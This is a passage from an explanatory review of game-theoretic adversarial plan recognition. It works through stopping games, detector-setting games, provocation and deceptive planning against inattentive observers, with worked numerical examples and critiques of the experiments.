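| 2.5 | Always guesses at the start | At most 25% | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | Always waits until certain | Never | 0.667 |
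| 1 | Always waits until certain | Makes no difference | 1 |

An observer that can respond faster doesn't always watch for longer. As *c* falls from 4 to 3, the observer commits earlier, because the actor loses less by taking long routes, which makes waiting less informative. Waiting is worthwhile only when *c* drops below 2, because the observer can then let the actor pass P, see which way it turns, and still have a better than even chance of protecting the goal.

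The actor faces a related trade-off because a longer route can make its goal harder to guess but takes more time. *Delay-Predictability Trade-offs in Reaching a Secret Goal* studies an agent that wants to reach its goal quickly while an adversary tries to predict that goal.

### Finding the best moment on a larger map

Real maps have too many routes for a table of this kind, so Bernardini and colleagues describe the observer's strategy using prefixes. A prefix is the part of a route the actor has covered so far. A prefix cut is a set of prefixes that contains exactly one from every route on the list. The observer commits when the actor's path so far matches a prefix in the cut, which will happen whichever route the actor takes. A second rule assigns a goal to each prefix in the cut.

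On the two-goal map, an observer who guesses at the start uses the cut {*o*}, one who commits at the first crossing uses {*o*S₁, *o*S₂, *o*P}, and one who waits until certain uses {*o*S₁, *o*S₂, *o*PR₁, *o*PR₂}. The other 18 of the map's 21 prefix cuts only delay a decision that the observer could make earlier with the same information.

The number of cuts grows very quickly. Suppose an actor meets five crossings in a row and can go two ways at each. There are only 32 routes but 458,330 prefix cuts, and a sixth crossing raises the number of cuts to about 210 billion. A city map has too many cuts to list, so the usual method for solving a zero-sum game, a linear program over every strategy, is impractical.

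Finding the observer's best response to a given actor is much easier, because it is an optimal stopping problem, in which one decides when to stop observing and act. *Stochastic Optimal Stopping* traces such problems to Abraham Wald's work on statistical testing, where an investigator decides how many samples to take before choosing between two hypotheses. Unlike Wald's samples, an actor's steps are chosen with the observer in mind, but the two problems have the same form once the observer takes the actor's mixture of routes as fixed.

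For each prefix α, the observer first works out what it would earn by committing there:

stop(α) = max over *g* of P(*g* | α) × E[*q*(remaining distance) | α, *g*]

The expected payoff from protecting goal *g* is the posterior probability of *g* times the average chance of protecting it in time, so the best choice is not always the likeliest goal. Suppose the observer believes that the actor is heading for a goal 1 unit away with probability 0.6, or for one 3 units away with probability 0.4. If the chance of protecting a goal *x* units away in time is *q*(*x*) = *x*/4, protecting the nearer goal earns 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and protecting the farther one earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The observer should protect the farther goal, because it would probably be too late to protect the nearer one.

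The observer then compares stopping with carrying on:

V(α) = max { stop(α), Σ P(α′ | α) V(α′) }

The sum runs over the prefixes α′ that are one step longer than α, and each P(α′ | α) comes from how often the actor uses each route. Since the value at the end of every route is known, the observer can calculate the earlier values by working backwards. It commits at the first prefix where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. Lecture notes from Brown University give the standard version of this recursion, which can include an explicit penalty for each further observation. In the recognition game, the penalty for watching is the distance the actor covers in the meantime.

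Suppose an actor on the two-goal map uses short and long routes equally often, and *q*(*x*) = *x*/4. At R₁ or R₂, stopping is worth 1/4. At P, stopping and continuing are each worth 1/4. At S₁ or S₂, stopping is worth 1/2 and continuing is worth nothing. At the start, continuing is worth 3/8, the average of 1/2 at S₁ or S₂ and 1/4 at P. Stopping there is worth 7/16, so the observer should stop and act immediately. If the actor used short routes three-quarters of the time, continuing from the start would be worth 7/16 and stopping 13/32, so the observer should keep watching.

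The observer needs only one comparison per prefix and never has to list the cuts. Bernardini and colleagues prove that the prefixes where the recursion first returns "stop" form a valid cut, and that no other cut does better against the same actor.

The actor's best response is simpler still, because its choice of route to one goal has no effect on its payoff when it has another. For each goal *g* it picks the route that minimizes

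Σ P(observer commits at α to *g*) × *q*(remaining distance at α)

where the sum runs over the prefixes α of that route. Against the equilibrium observer on the two-goal map, the short route to *d*₁ costs the actor 1/3 × 3/4 for a correct guess at the start plus 1/3 × 1/2 for a commitment at S₁. That makes 5/12. The long route costs 1/3 × 1 at the start plus 1/12 for a later commitment, which is also 5/12. With five goals and 1,000 routes to each, the actor has 10¹⁵ combinations to choose from, but it needs only five separate searches through 1,000 routes.

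### Solving the game by repeated best responses

A best response to one opponent may do poorly against another. To reach an equilibrium, Bernardini and colleagues use fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950. Each side starts with any strategy. In every later round, each side finds its best response to the average of the other's strategies so far and adds that response to its own average. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in a zero-sum game the payoffs guaranteed by the two average strategies converge to the value of the game.

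In an example on the two-goal map with *q*(*x*) = *x*/4, the observer starts by waiting and the actor starts by taking a short route. A side that is indifferent switches to the option it did not use last. The table shows the averages after some rounds. The fourth column is the payoff the observer's average strategy guarantees, and the last column is the most any observer could earn against the actor's average strategy.

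| Rounds | Observer guesses at the start | Actor takes short routes | Observer is guaranteed | Actor concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 67% | 17% | 0.417 | 0.479 |
| 15 | 87% | 67% | 0.392 | 0.417 |
| 20 | 65% | 75% | 0.413 | 0.438 |

The value always lies between the last two columns, so a user can stop at any time and know how large the remaining error can be. The bounds don't improve steadily. The observer reaches its equilibrium mixture in round 6 and then drifts away, because the actor's average still contains too many long routes and the best response is to keep guessing at the start. But each average is itself a strategy, so the observer can keep the best one it has found. By round 15 the best lower and upper bounds have met at 5/12, which solves the game. They can meet because the map is small, and on larger maps they usually only approach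 each other.

The guard must finish computing its strategy by fictitious play first, then draw from the final mixture each time it plays. UCLA's teaching notes *Approximating the Solution* warn against using fictitious play in a live contest, because an opponent who knows the method can predict each move. In one of the exercises, a player who always plays the best response to the opponent's average past play scores zero in every round, although choosing at random with the right probabilities would guarantee about 0.59. An actor who knew the method would exploit the guard in the same way. In rounds when the guard's records led it to wait, the actor would take a long route and hold the guard to 1/4. In rounds when they led it to guess, the actor would take a short route and hold it to 3/8.

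Robinson's proof does not guarantee that fictitious play converges quickly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, so halving the error would take four times as many rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten options per side in which the error shrinks no faster than *t* to the power −1/3, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, built a similar game for every power −1/*k*. For *k* = 4, the game has 20 options per side, and halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

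Abernethy and colleagues designed these games to converge slowly, so we can't use them to estimate how long a road map takes. But they show that running many rounds does not guarantee accuracy, even in games far smaller than the recognition game on a city map. The gap between the two bounds is better evidence of accuracy, and it requires no extra computation because each round already computes the best responses that determine it. Bernardini and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance and report the observer's average payoff and the running time, but not this gap.

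Fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria but may never settle on one of them, although Bernardini and colleagues state that it converges to an equilibrium. Moon (2026) gives a simple example in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. One player earns 1 for matching the other's choice between two options, but the other player also has a safe option that concedes only 1/4. Any mixture that gives each of the two options a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 then guarantees the first player 1/4. Moon proves that in games with such a broad range of fully mixed equilibria, a player that starts without prior beliefs never settles on one mixture, however it breaks ties.

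The observer on the two-goal map also has many equilibrium strategies, because it can divide its waiting between the two later cuts in any proportion. They all guarantee the same level of protection, and a mixture close to one of them guarantees almost as much. Two runs of the program may therefore give the guard different instructions even though neither run has failed.

### Tests on a grid and a city map

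Bernardini and colleagues tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid without obstacles and on a 256 × 256 map of part of Shanghai, a standard benchmark for route planning. They placed the start and two to five goals at random, and ran 200 problems for each combination of map and number of goals. For each goal, a program listed up to 1,000 routes. Fictitious play ran for 10,000 rounds on the grid and 1,000 on the Shanghai map.

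The payoff was *q*(*x*) = min(1, *tx*/*M*), where *x* is the distance the actor still has to go, *M* is the length of the longest route on the list, and *t* is a whole number from 1 to 4. At *t* = 1, protection is certain only if the actor still has the full length *M* to go, while at *t* = 4 a quarter of that is enough. A higher *t* corresponds to a smaller *c* in the earlier table.

The computed strategy was compared with two fixed rules. The first commits at the start to the goal farthest away. The second draws a perimeter around each goal, at half the distance from the start to that goal, and commits to the first goal whose perimeter the actor crosses. If the actor enters several perimeters at once, the rule picks among those goals at random.

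The computed strategy achieved a considerably higher payoff than either rule, and its lead grew with the number of goals. The observer's payoff rose with *t*, since a higher *t* never lowers the chance of successful protection. The payoff typically fell as the number of goals grew, but on the Shanghai map it rose slightly from four goals to five, both for the computed strategy and for the perimeter rule. Bernardini and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the map and its obstacles. Running time rose roughly in line with the number of goals on the grid, and less regularly on the Shanghai map.

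The computed strategy's first place is not very surprising. If the computation is close to an equilibrium, no other rule can do much better against the equilibrium actor or against one that adapts. The experiments show how large the lead is and give evidence that the method can handle maps of this size.

The size of the lead depends on how weak the two rules are. If five goals are equally likely, an observer that always protects the farthest one is right one time in five. The perimeter rule fails on the two-goal map. Each goal is 3 units from the start, so its perimeter lies 1.5 units from the goal. On a short route the actor passes S₁ at 2 units from the goal, and the next crossing is the goal itself, so the rule commits too late and earns nothing. A finer map would give it more chances to react, but an actor who knows where the perimeters are can still plan around them. Bernardini and colleagues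 did not compare their strategy with existing recognition programs, arguing that the frameworks are too different because those programs return probabilities for the goals and have no rule for when to act.

The list of routes is a more serious limitation. The program adds routes from shortest to longest, and a grid has many equally short ones. If a goal is ten blocks east and ten blocks north of the start, 184,756 routes share the shortest length, so a list of 1,000 contains no detours. Even at eight blocks by five there are 1,287. In many of the grid problems, then, the actor could hide its goal by going north before turning east or west, but it could not walk toward a false goal and turn back, as the deceptive planners of the previous section do. The tests are therefore much better evidence about how an observer handles ambiguous routes than about how it handles long feints.

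The guarantee also holds only for routes on the list. If the actor leaves the list, the observer may see a prefix for which its strategy has no instruction. A longer list reduces this risk, but it adds prefixes to the computation, and the extra routes help the actor. If the two-goal map had no long routes, the observer would wait and earn 1/2, but the long routes reduce that to 5/12.

Both sides compute their strategies before play starts and do not revise them. Bernardini and colleagues leave for future work a version in which each side learns from the other's moves. Their observer protects one goal, once, so the model does not cover a guard that can change position at every step. They also treat all goals as equally important, though they expect that to be easy to change. They use the same function *q* for every goal, even though a guard's base is rarely equally far from all of them.

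The observer also sees every step the actor takes. If it could not see the crossings S₁ and S₂ on the two-goal map, it would have no reason to wait for the actor to reach one, and the long routes would lose much of their purpose. Bernardini and colleagues list an observer that sees only some of the actor's movements as another extension.

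## What should an observer look at when the agent prefers hidden plans?

The observer in the stopping game sees every step and only has to decide when to act. Most real observers have more to watch than their sensors can cover, and an agent who knows this can choose a plan that is hard to see.

Braynov (2006) described an early game between a planner and an observer in *Adversarial planning and plan recognition*. According to *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, 2012), the planner moves through an attack graph, a map of the steps that lead from a starting point to a few possible goals. With each move, the observer removes one edge from the graph. Both players choose at the same time, and both know the current position.

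Suppose the actor is at a junction with one edge to A, worth 3, and another to B, worth 1. If the observer removes the edge that the actor tries to cross, the actor is stuck for a turn, and the observer can then remove the other edge. This is the same choice the guard faced between A and B, so the observer should remove the edge to A three times in four, which limits its average loss to 0.75. Braynov argues that rational players would play such an equilibrium, but the paper reports no experiments and relies on a separate plan recognition program. In this game, the actor has little to hide except its next move.

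### A game over detector settings

Lisý and colleagues give the actor much more to hide. In their game, neither side ever sees the other's actions directly. The game has five parts:

- *A*, the set of actions open to the actor, which may include doing nothing
- *P*, the set of plans, which are the legal sequences of those actions
- *g*, the value of each plan to the actor if nobody observes it
- *D*, the set of sensors or detector settings, from which the observer picks one at each step
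- *m*, a confusion matrix for each setting, which gives the probability that the observer sees action *o* when the actor performs action *a*

Both sides know all five parts. At each step, the actor takes an action and the observer picks a setting at the same moment. The observer then receives an observation drawn at random from the confusion matrix. The actor never learns which settings the observer used, and the observer learns only what its detectors report.

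When the actor completes a plan, its payoff is

*u* = *g*(plan) / (1 + number of actions correctly observed)

The game is zero-sum, so the observer tries to minimize the actor's payoff. A plan worth 86 earns the actor 86 if the observer detects none of its actions, 43 after one detection, and about 28.7 after two. The first detection reduces the payoff most, so an observer should spread its detections evenly. Detecting exactly one action every time holds the actor to 43, while an even chance of detecting two or none gives it 57.3 on average.

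The payoff formula gives a harmless lookup the same weight as the final break-in, doesn't penalize false alarms, and doesn't directly reward the observer for naming the plan. Lisý and colleagues point out that their method also works with other payoff functions.

A small example shows how the observer should choose. The actor can flood a server, which is worth 100, or quietly guess a password, which is worth 80. Each plan takes one step. The observer's high-traffic setting detects the flood 90% of the time and the guessing 30% of the time, and its low-traffic setting reverses these rates. An observer that misses the action sees nothing. The table gives the actor's average payoff.

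| | Actor floods the server | Actor guesses the password |
|---|---|---|
| High-traffic setting | 55 | 68 |
| Low-traffic setting | 85 | 44 |

In equilibrium, the observer uses the high-traffic setting 76% of the time, the actor floods the server 44% of the time, and the actor earns 62.2 on average. If the observer always watched for the more valuable plan, the actor would switch to guessing passwords and earn 68. If the observer chose a setting by tossing a coin, the actor would flood the server and earn 70. An observer that thought both plans equally likely and only wanted to reduce its uncertainty would have no reason to prefer either setting, because the two are symmetric and so equally informative.

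### The most likely plan

Lisý and colleagues' game has two solutions. The pair of equilibrium strategies determines which setting the observer should use, and a posterior over the plans shows what the actor is probably doing. In the example, suppose the high-traffic setting reports nothing. The actor either flooded the server and escaped detection, with probability 0.44 × 0.1, or guessed the password and escaped detection, with probability 0.56 × 0.7. The posterior probability of guessing is therefore about 0.90, up from 0.56. The observer can learn this much from an empty report only because it knows how often each plan would produce one.

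Sometimes the observer doesn't need any reports to predict the plan. If guessing the password were worth only 60, flooding would earn the actor more under either setting, so the actor would always flood the server.

Lisý and colleagues use this principle in an example that distinguishes three kinds of recognizer. The actor has plans A, B and C, with expected utilities of 9, 9 and 7. The observations alone give the plans probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

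| Recognizer | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: uses the observations only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | C |
| Utility-based: multiplies by expected utility | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | C |
| Strictly rational: rules out plans that are not optimal | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | B |

The utility-based rule comes from Mao and Gratch (2004). Lisý and colleagues object that it still treats all plans as equally likely beforehand, although a rational actor would never choose C.

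The strict answer doesn't require the actor to be perfectly rational here. If the actor chose A and B equally often, B would remain the best answer as long as the actor chose C less than about 23% of the time. It matters more whether the values 9, 9 and 7 already account for detection. Lisý and colleagues call them expected utilities, and if they include the risk of detection, choosing C is a mistake.

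If the values are those of undetected plans, the answer changes. Suppose the observer can watch for only one plan at a time and, if the actor is following that plan, always detects exactly one of its actions, which halves the payoff. An observer that rules out C will split its attention equally between A and B. The actor then earns an average of 6.75 from A or B and 7 from C, so C is its best plan. In equilibrium, the observer watches for C only 4% of the time, but the actor chooses C 39% of the time and A and B 30% each. With the actor's frequencies as priors, the same evidence gives C a posterior of 0.56. An observer therefore can't discard a plan just because it is worth less than the others.

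### Searching two trees at once

A linear program can in principle solve Lisý and colleagues' game exactly, but the game tree is far too large. If each side has five choices per step and there are five possible observations, a ten-step game has more than 10²⁰ branches.

Lisý and colleagues shrink the problem with signal trees, each containing only what one player can know. The actor receives no information, so its tree is the tree of its possible plans. The observer's tree alternates between the setting it chooses and the observation it receives. In the ten-step example, the actor's tree has fewer than 10⁷ branches and the observer's has fewer than 10¹⁴. The trees lose no information, because two branches of the same length, one from each tree, together describe a complete game. The program calculates the payoff from the two branches when needed.

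The observer's tree is still too big to search completely, so the program samples it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that plays many simulated games and gradually favors the choices that did well. Lisý and colleagues run two such searches side by side. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a plan by moving down the actor's tree. When it reaches the edge of the part explored so far, it adds the next possible actions to the tree and completes the plan at random.
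2. It moves down the observer's tree in a similar way. At each step it picks a setting, and then draws an observation from that setting's confusion matrix, using the action that the actor has just taken in the simulated plan.
3. It calculates the payoff from the plan and the observations.
4. It records the payoff at every node it passed through in both trees, as a gain for the actor and a loss for the observer.

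For example, the program might pick a plan worth 81 in which the actor sends infected emails, connects to a computer, scans for a service and identifies its version. If the simulated detectors get two of these actions right, the payoff is 27. This payoff slightly raises or lowers the program's estimate of each action in the plan, depending on that action's earlier results, and does the same for the observer's settings.

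Pechoucek, Bartos and colleagues warn in their slide presentation *GAMNEP Game-theoretic approach to network intrusion detection* that UCT, the standard rule for picking branches in games like Go, doesn't converge to a good solution when players move simultaneously. They use a rule called Exp3.1, which keeps choosing branches at random but gives those with better records a higher probability.

The observer goes on computing during the game. After each step, it keeps only the part of its own tree that matches the setting it used and the report it received. It can't do the same with the actor's tree, because it doesn't know which action the actor took. Instead it keeps a list of the *k* most likely positions and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

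P(*a* | *o*) = P(*o* | *a*) P(*a*) / Σ P(*o* | *a*′) P(*a*′)

P(*a*) is the search's estimate of how often a rational actor would take action *a*, and P(*o* | *a*) comes from the confusion matrix. Each new round of simulation starts from a position drawn from a list of possible positions. The list saves time, but if the actor's true position drops off, it can't return, because the next list contains only continuations of the positions on the current one. If the actor opens with an unlikely action, the observer may therefore leave its true position out of the calculations for the rest of the game.

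### Tests on simulated and real networks

Lisý and colleagues tested their method on a simplified computer network. The actor has 12 actions, such as scanning the network or flooding a service, which combine into more than 150,000 legal plans worth between 0 and 120. The observer is an intrusion detection system with three settings. Each action belongs to a class that produces high, medium or low traffic, and the chance of identifying it correctly is 90%, 60% or 30%. The system reports a misidentified action as any of the others with equal probability.

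To find plans that a rational actor might choose, Lisý and colleagues ran the search for ten minutes and picked five plans that it sampled often. The most common accounted for 30% of the samples and the least common for slightly more than 1%. The search-based observer then faced each plan 200 times, with two minutes of computation per step. They compared it with observers that always used one setting or chose a setting at random, and with one that knew the plan and always used the best setting for each action. The actor's payoff was significantly lower against the search-based observer than against the fixed and random observers, and only slightly higher than against the observer that knew the plan.

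Part of this advantage may come from interpreting the detector's reports better, which could reduce the actor's payoff even if all the observers used the same settings. The other observers reported whatever the detector showed, while the search reported the most likely action given both the detector's report and its model of the actor. Lisý and colleagues note this effect when they explain how their method can beat the observer that knows the plan.

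The search ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs, and the median rank was 5. These results are less impressive than they would be if all 150,000 possible plans had been equally likely at the start. All five test plans came from the same algorithm's list of likely plans. If, as seems probable, the plan with 30% of the samples was the most likely of all, an observer with no sensors could have guessed it every time and been right in 20% of the runs.

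The observer did best on the two most likely plans and worst on the least likely, which was also the most valuable of the five, at 93. Lisý and colleagues expected this, because the less likely plans have a greater chance of being irrational. But against an exact equilibrium strategy, no plan gives the actor more than the value of the game, so an irrational actor should never do better than a rational one. If the least likely plan gave more, a strategic actor would switch to it.

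Checking for this requires an actor that searches for the best plan against the finished observer. The experiment had no such actor, and no actor was trained against the observer. If the average plan has five steps, at two minutes per step, one machine would take almost three years to run all 150,000 plans once. Running the 100 most valuable plans 20 times each would take about two weeks and would still be a useful test.

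Pechoucek and colleagues also report a test on real network data, with 22 detectors, 13 types of action, one real attack and ten simulated ones. In their results, a lower number means the observer did better.

| How the observer chose its detector | Actor's mean payoff |
|---|---|
| Best choice in hindsight | 36.17 |
| Search, with a limited number of samples | 38.68 |
| Random choice | 41.48 |
| Existing detection system, without strategic reasoning | 41.99 |
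| Worst choice in hindsight | 47.88 |
| No observations | 95.00 |

The search closed about half the gap between a random choice and the best possible one. But even the worst choices cut the actor's payoff from 95 to 48, so most of the protection came from having detectors at all.

The test was easier than real surveillance because Pechoucek and colleagues marked the five-minute periods in which the actor was active, and their model assumes that everybody knows when the game starts. A real intruder chooses when to begin, and the observer may watch harmless traffic for months before that.

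### Does the search reach an equilibrium?

In 2012, Lisý and colleagues had no proof that their search converges to an equilibrium. They relied on a result for games with a single simultaneous move, where two players using Exp3.1 approach an equilibrium on average. In a longer game, the payoff from an early choice depends on later choices that the search is still adjusting, so the result doesn't carry over automatically.

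Some of the same researchers later proved part of what was missing. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) studied games in which players move at the same time but otherwise see everything. They proved that the search eventually gets close to an equilibrium if its selection rule is approximately Hannan consistent and explores enough. A Hannan consistent rule does as well in the long run as the best single option would have done in hindsight.

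*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2015) showed that Hannan consistency alone doesn't guarantee convergence, but small changes to the algorithm fix this. A 2018 version of the paper reports that convergence is guaranteed if the search also averages over the players' joint actions, but that it was slower in experiments.

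None of these proofs covers the recognition game, because its players don't see each other's past actions. Each position in the observer's tree could have arisen from many plans, and the probability of each plan changes as the actor's side of the search learns. According to the 2018 paper, a guarantee exists for such games, but it requires each rule to learn from counterfactual values. These values weight outcomes by how likely chance and the other player are to bring about the situation, and they are often hard to obtain.

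The observer's strategy can still be good without a proof. Because the game is zero-sum, the agent's best plan against a fixed observer strategy shows exactly how much the observer concedes by using it, as the gap between the two bounds does in fictitious play.

### Working backwards from an equilibrium

Lisý and colleagues' observer needs a complete list of the actor's plans and can only watch. Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues (2015), in *A Generative Game-Theoretic Framework for Adversarial Plan Recognition*, object to both limits. (They also say that the 2012 game doesn't handle simultaneous decisions, which seems to be a misreading.) Their program, PRESAGE, generates the plans itself, and its observer can act against the actor.

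PRESAGE first works out which actions are possible in each situation. An action needs a capability and an opportunity, and its chance of success is its reliability multiplied by the target's vulnerability. In one example, an armed attacker is near a military unit, a group of civilians and a bridge. The civilians are out of range and the attacker has nothing to blow up the bridge with, so it can only shoot at the unit, which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.7.

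The program builds a map of possible future situations. For each goal the actor might have, it sets up a separate zero-sum stochastic game, in which both sides act at once and their actions determine the probabilities of the next situation. Solving each game gives an equilibrium strategy for the actor and a response for the observer. When the real contest begins, the observer uses the moves it sees to calculate a posterior over the stored strategies, then uses the response that fits best.

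Equilibrium strategies help the observer infer the actor's goal because they give the probability of each action under each goal. If an actor pursuing goal A goes left at a junction 70% of the time and an actor pursuing goal B does so 20% of the time, seeing it go left raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.78. The observer doesn't have to guess how heavily the actor penalizes detours, which the cost-based formula requires. Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues (2016) call this inverse game-theoretic planning in the title of a later paper, *Adversarial Intention Recognition as Inverse Game-Theoretic Planning for Threat Assessment*. It is inverse because it infers a goal from behavior, whereas ordinary planning starts with the goal.

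PRESAGE doesn't capture deception because each of its games has only one possible goal. When it computes what an actor heading for A would do, it assumes the opponent knows the goal is A, so the actor gains nothing by appearing to head for B. A real observer doesn't know the goal, so a misleading move can help the actor. Le Guillarme and colleagues leave deception and concealment for future work, and also assume that the observer sees everything. They tested the program on an urban warfare scenario and describe the results as initial.

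In *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) model a zero-sum game in which only one side knows the true objective, so the other has to allow for an opponent that actively masks it. Methods that infer objectives from a game usually assume that the players know each other's objectives, which often isn't true of drivers in a city or people who are bargaining. In *What Do Agents Think Others Would Do?*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) therefore try to infer what each player believes about the others. These beliefs matter to an observer because an actor that misjudges what the observer wants may hide the wrong thing.

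### Provoking the actor

An observer that can act may also be able to create evidence by provoking a reaction from the agent. *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions* (Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues, 2011) describes a video game player who can't tell what an opponent intends and so does something the opponent is likely to react to.

The program represents each possible behavior as a set of states, with events that make the opponent switch from one state to another. The observer can cause some of these events. For each of those, the program simulates the opponent's possible reactions and calculates how much they would reduce the observer's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the observer is sure and 1 bit when there are two equally likely possibilities. If the best event would reduce uncertainty enough, a planner works out how to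 cause it.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be patrolling or preparing a raid, and the observer leaves a supply truck unguarded. If raiders always attack the truck and patrols never do, the reaction reveals the plan and removes the full bit of uncertainty. If raiders attack 80% of the time and patrols 20%, either reaction leaves the observer 80% sure of the plan, and the uncertainty falls by only 0.28 bits.

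Bisson and colleagues tested the method in 500 scenarios. In each, the opponent pursued two of five behaviors that began in very similar ways. Their program gave the correct goals an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for PHATT, the plan recognition program it was based on. It also recognized the goals earlier, by about 20% of the plan's length. Provocation sometimes made a wrong explanation look more likely at first, but later observations usually corrected this. The method considers only the opponent's immediate reaction, and they warn that provoking an opponent could leave the observer vulnerable.

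The opponents in these scenarios followed scripts and picked their actions at random from their plans, without considering why the truck was unguarded. A raider that suspects a test can ignore the truck, and if patrols ignore it too, the observer learns nothing. If the truck is worth 0.3 to the raider and staying hidden is worth 0.5, it will leave the truck alone. A provocation therefore works against a strategic actor only if the actor loses more by resisting it than by being recognized. Bisson and colleagues choose the provocation that reduces uncertainty most, without considering either loss.

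### Exploiting what the observer ignores

Entropy has another drawback as a guide to what to watch, since some uncertainty doesn't matter. A driver who has to brake when the car in front slows down doesn't need to know how fast the other cars are going. Karabag, Milzman and Topcu (2025), in *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness*, therefore weight uncertainty by its consequences. At each step, their observer picks the sensors that minimize

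Σ *H*(*s*) × Δ(*s*)

where the sum runs over all possible situations *s*. *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty that would remain about whether the observer is in situation *s*. Δ(*s*) is the difference there between its best and worst choice of action, with the choices in a game limited to those its equilibrium strategy uses somewhere. The observer then picks the action with the highest expected value, on the assumption that it will know everything from the next step onward.

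Karabag and colleagues prove that this works well against an actor that behaves as expected. If the weighted uncertainty never exceeds α, the observer loses at most α / (1 − γ) compared with an observer that sees everything, where γ is the factor by which future payoffs shrink at each step. The bound can be loose, since it equals 100α when γ = 0.99. It also requires the observer's beliefs to match the true probabilities, and an actor can deliberately break that condition.

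In a small example game, the actor first goes left or right, and chance then decides between up and down. The observer has to match its action to the resulting corner, and the correct action for "up" on one side is wrong on the other. Going right is slightly better for an actor that is being watched perfectly, so the observer assumes the actor will go right. One sensor distinguishes up from down and the other distinguishes left from right. The observer uses only the first, because it believes it already knows the side. If the actor goes left, the observer earns nothing, and the sensor's readings remain consistent with the observer's mistaken belief.

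Suppose the actor stays in its corner, future payoffs shrink by 10% per step, and a correct response earns the observer 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Against the expected actor, the observer earns 8.1 in total. It could check the left-right sensor once, at its second look, and still remember whether the actor was up or down. It would lose nothing by doing this against the expected actor. Against an actor that went left, it would lose only the first step's payoff and still earn 8.1. Karabag and colleagues' rule never makes this check because it assigns no value to a sensor that can only confirm what the observer already believes. The observer must also give the actor some chance of going left, since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

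In their first experiment, the actor moves on a grid and tries to reach the top row as far as possible from the observer, which moves along that row. At each step the observer can check either the actor's horizontal or vertical position, and each sensor is right 70% of the time. The observer's payoff is minus the final distance between them, slightly discounted for time. With perfect observation, the game is worth −0.894 to the observer.

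The observer averaged −0.958 over 1,000 games against an actor that followed the expected strategy, and −2.876 against one that exploited the observer's beliefs, so the deceptive actor finished about three cells away on average instead of one. The expected actor doesn't move sideways early on, because an observer that saw it would have time to follow. The observer therefore spent the early steps checking the vertical position, and the deceptive actor used those steps to move sideways. When the observer did check the horizontal position, it sometimes dismissed the right answer as noise because it expected something else.

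In 100 randomly generated games with ten sensors each, the weighted rule did better than minimizing plain entropy or choosing sensors at random. But whichever rule the observer used, the actor gained by exploiting the observer's beliefs. The deceptive actor has a strong advantage in these tests because it knows every report the observer receives. But it plans only one step ahead, so in the left-right game it would miss the deception that an actor planning two steps ahead would find.

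An observer with limited sensors makes a mistake if it uses the equilibrium of a game with perfect observation, because the actor's best strategy changes when the observer can't see everything. In Lisý and colleagues' game, choosing what to watch is part of the equilibrium, so the observer sometimes checks for the plan it considers less valuable. In the example with the two detector settings, it does so about one time in four.

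## How can an observer protect the right place at every step?

An observer that can guard a different place at each step can keep watching while it acts. A wrong guess leaves the right place unprotected for only one step, whereas an observer that commits once loses everything if it guesses wrong. In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues model this as a zero-sum game on a graph. The actor's goal is drawn at random from a set of candidates, with probabilities that both sides know. At each step the actor moves to a neighboring point, and at the same moment the observer picks one candidate goal to guard. The observer sees where the actor goes, but the actor never learns which goal the observer guarded.

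At each step, the actor loses *d* and the observer gains it. If the observer is guarding the actor's true goal during that step, the actor loses a further *q*, which represents the time the observer has had to strengthen the right place. The game ends when the actor reaches its goal and collects a fixed reward. The formulas below omit this reward because the actor collects it exactly once on any route.

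### Tolls on the map

Ang and colleagues restrict the observer to strategies that depend only on the actor's current position, because a strategy based on everything the actor has done so far would need an instruction for every possible path. On a grid with four moves per step, there are more than a million possible paths after ten steps. A strategy that uses only the current position is a table of probabilities *f*(*g*, *s*), the chance that the observer guards goal *g* when the actor is at *s*. On a 6 × 6 grid with three candidate goals, the table has 108 entries.

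An actor facing such a table has an easy problem. Leaving point *s* costs it

*d* + *q* × *f*(*g*, *s*)

on average, where *g* is its true goal. This works like a road toll that never changes, so the actor only has to find the cheapest route through the tolls, which is an ordinary shortest-path problem. It gains nothing by remembering its past moves or by walking in circles.

The street grid, with goal A northeast of the start and goal B northwest, shows how this affects different rules for the observer. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, with *q* = 1 and *d* = 0, so an actor is penalized only for steps during which the observer guards its goal. The table gives the average number of such steps for an actor going to B.

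| Observer's rule | West, then north | North, then west | One block east, north, then west | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Guards the goal nearer to the actor | 9.5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Hedges | 8.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

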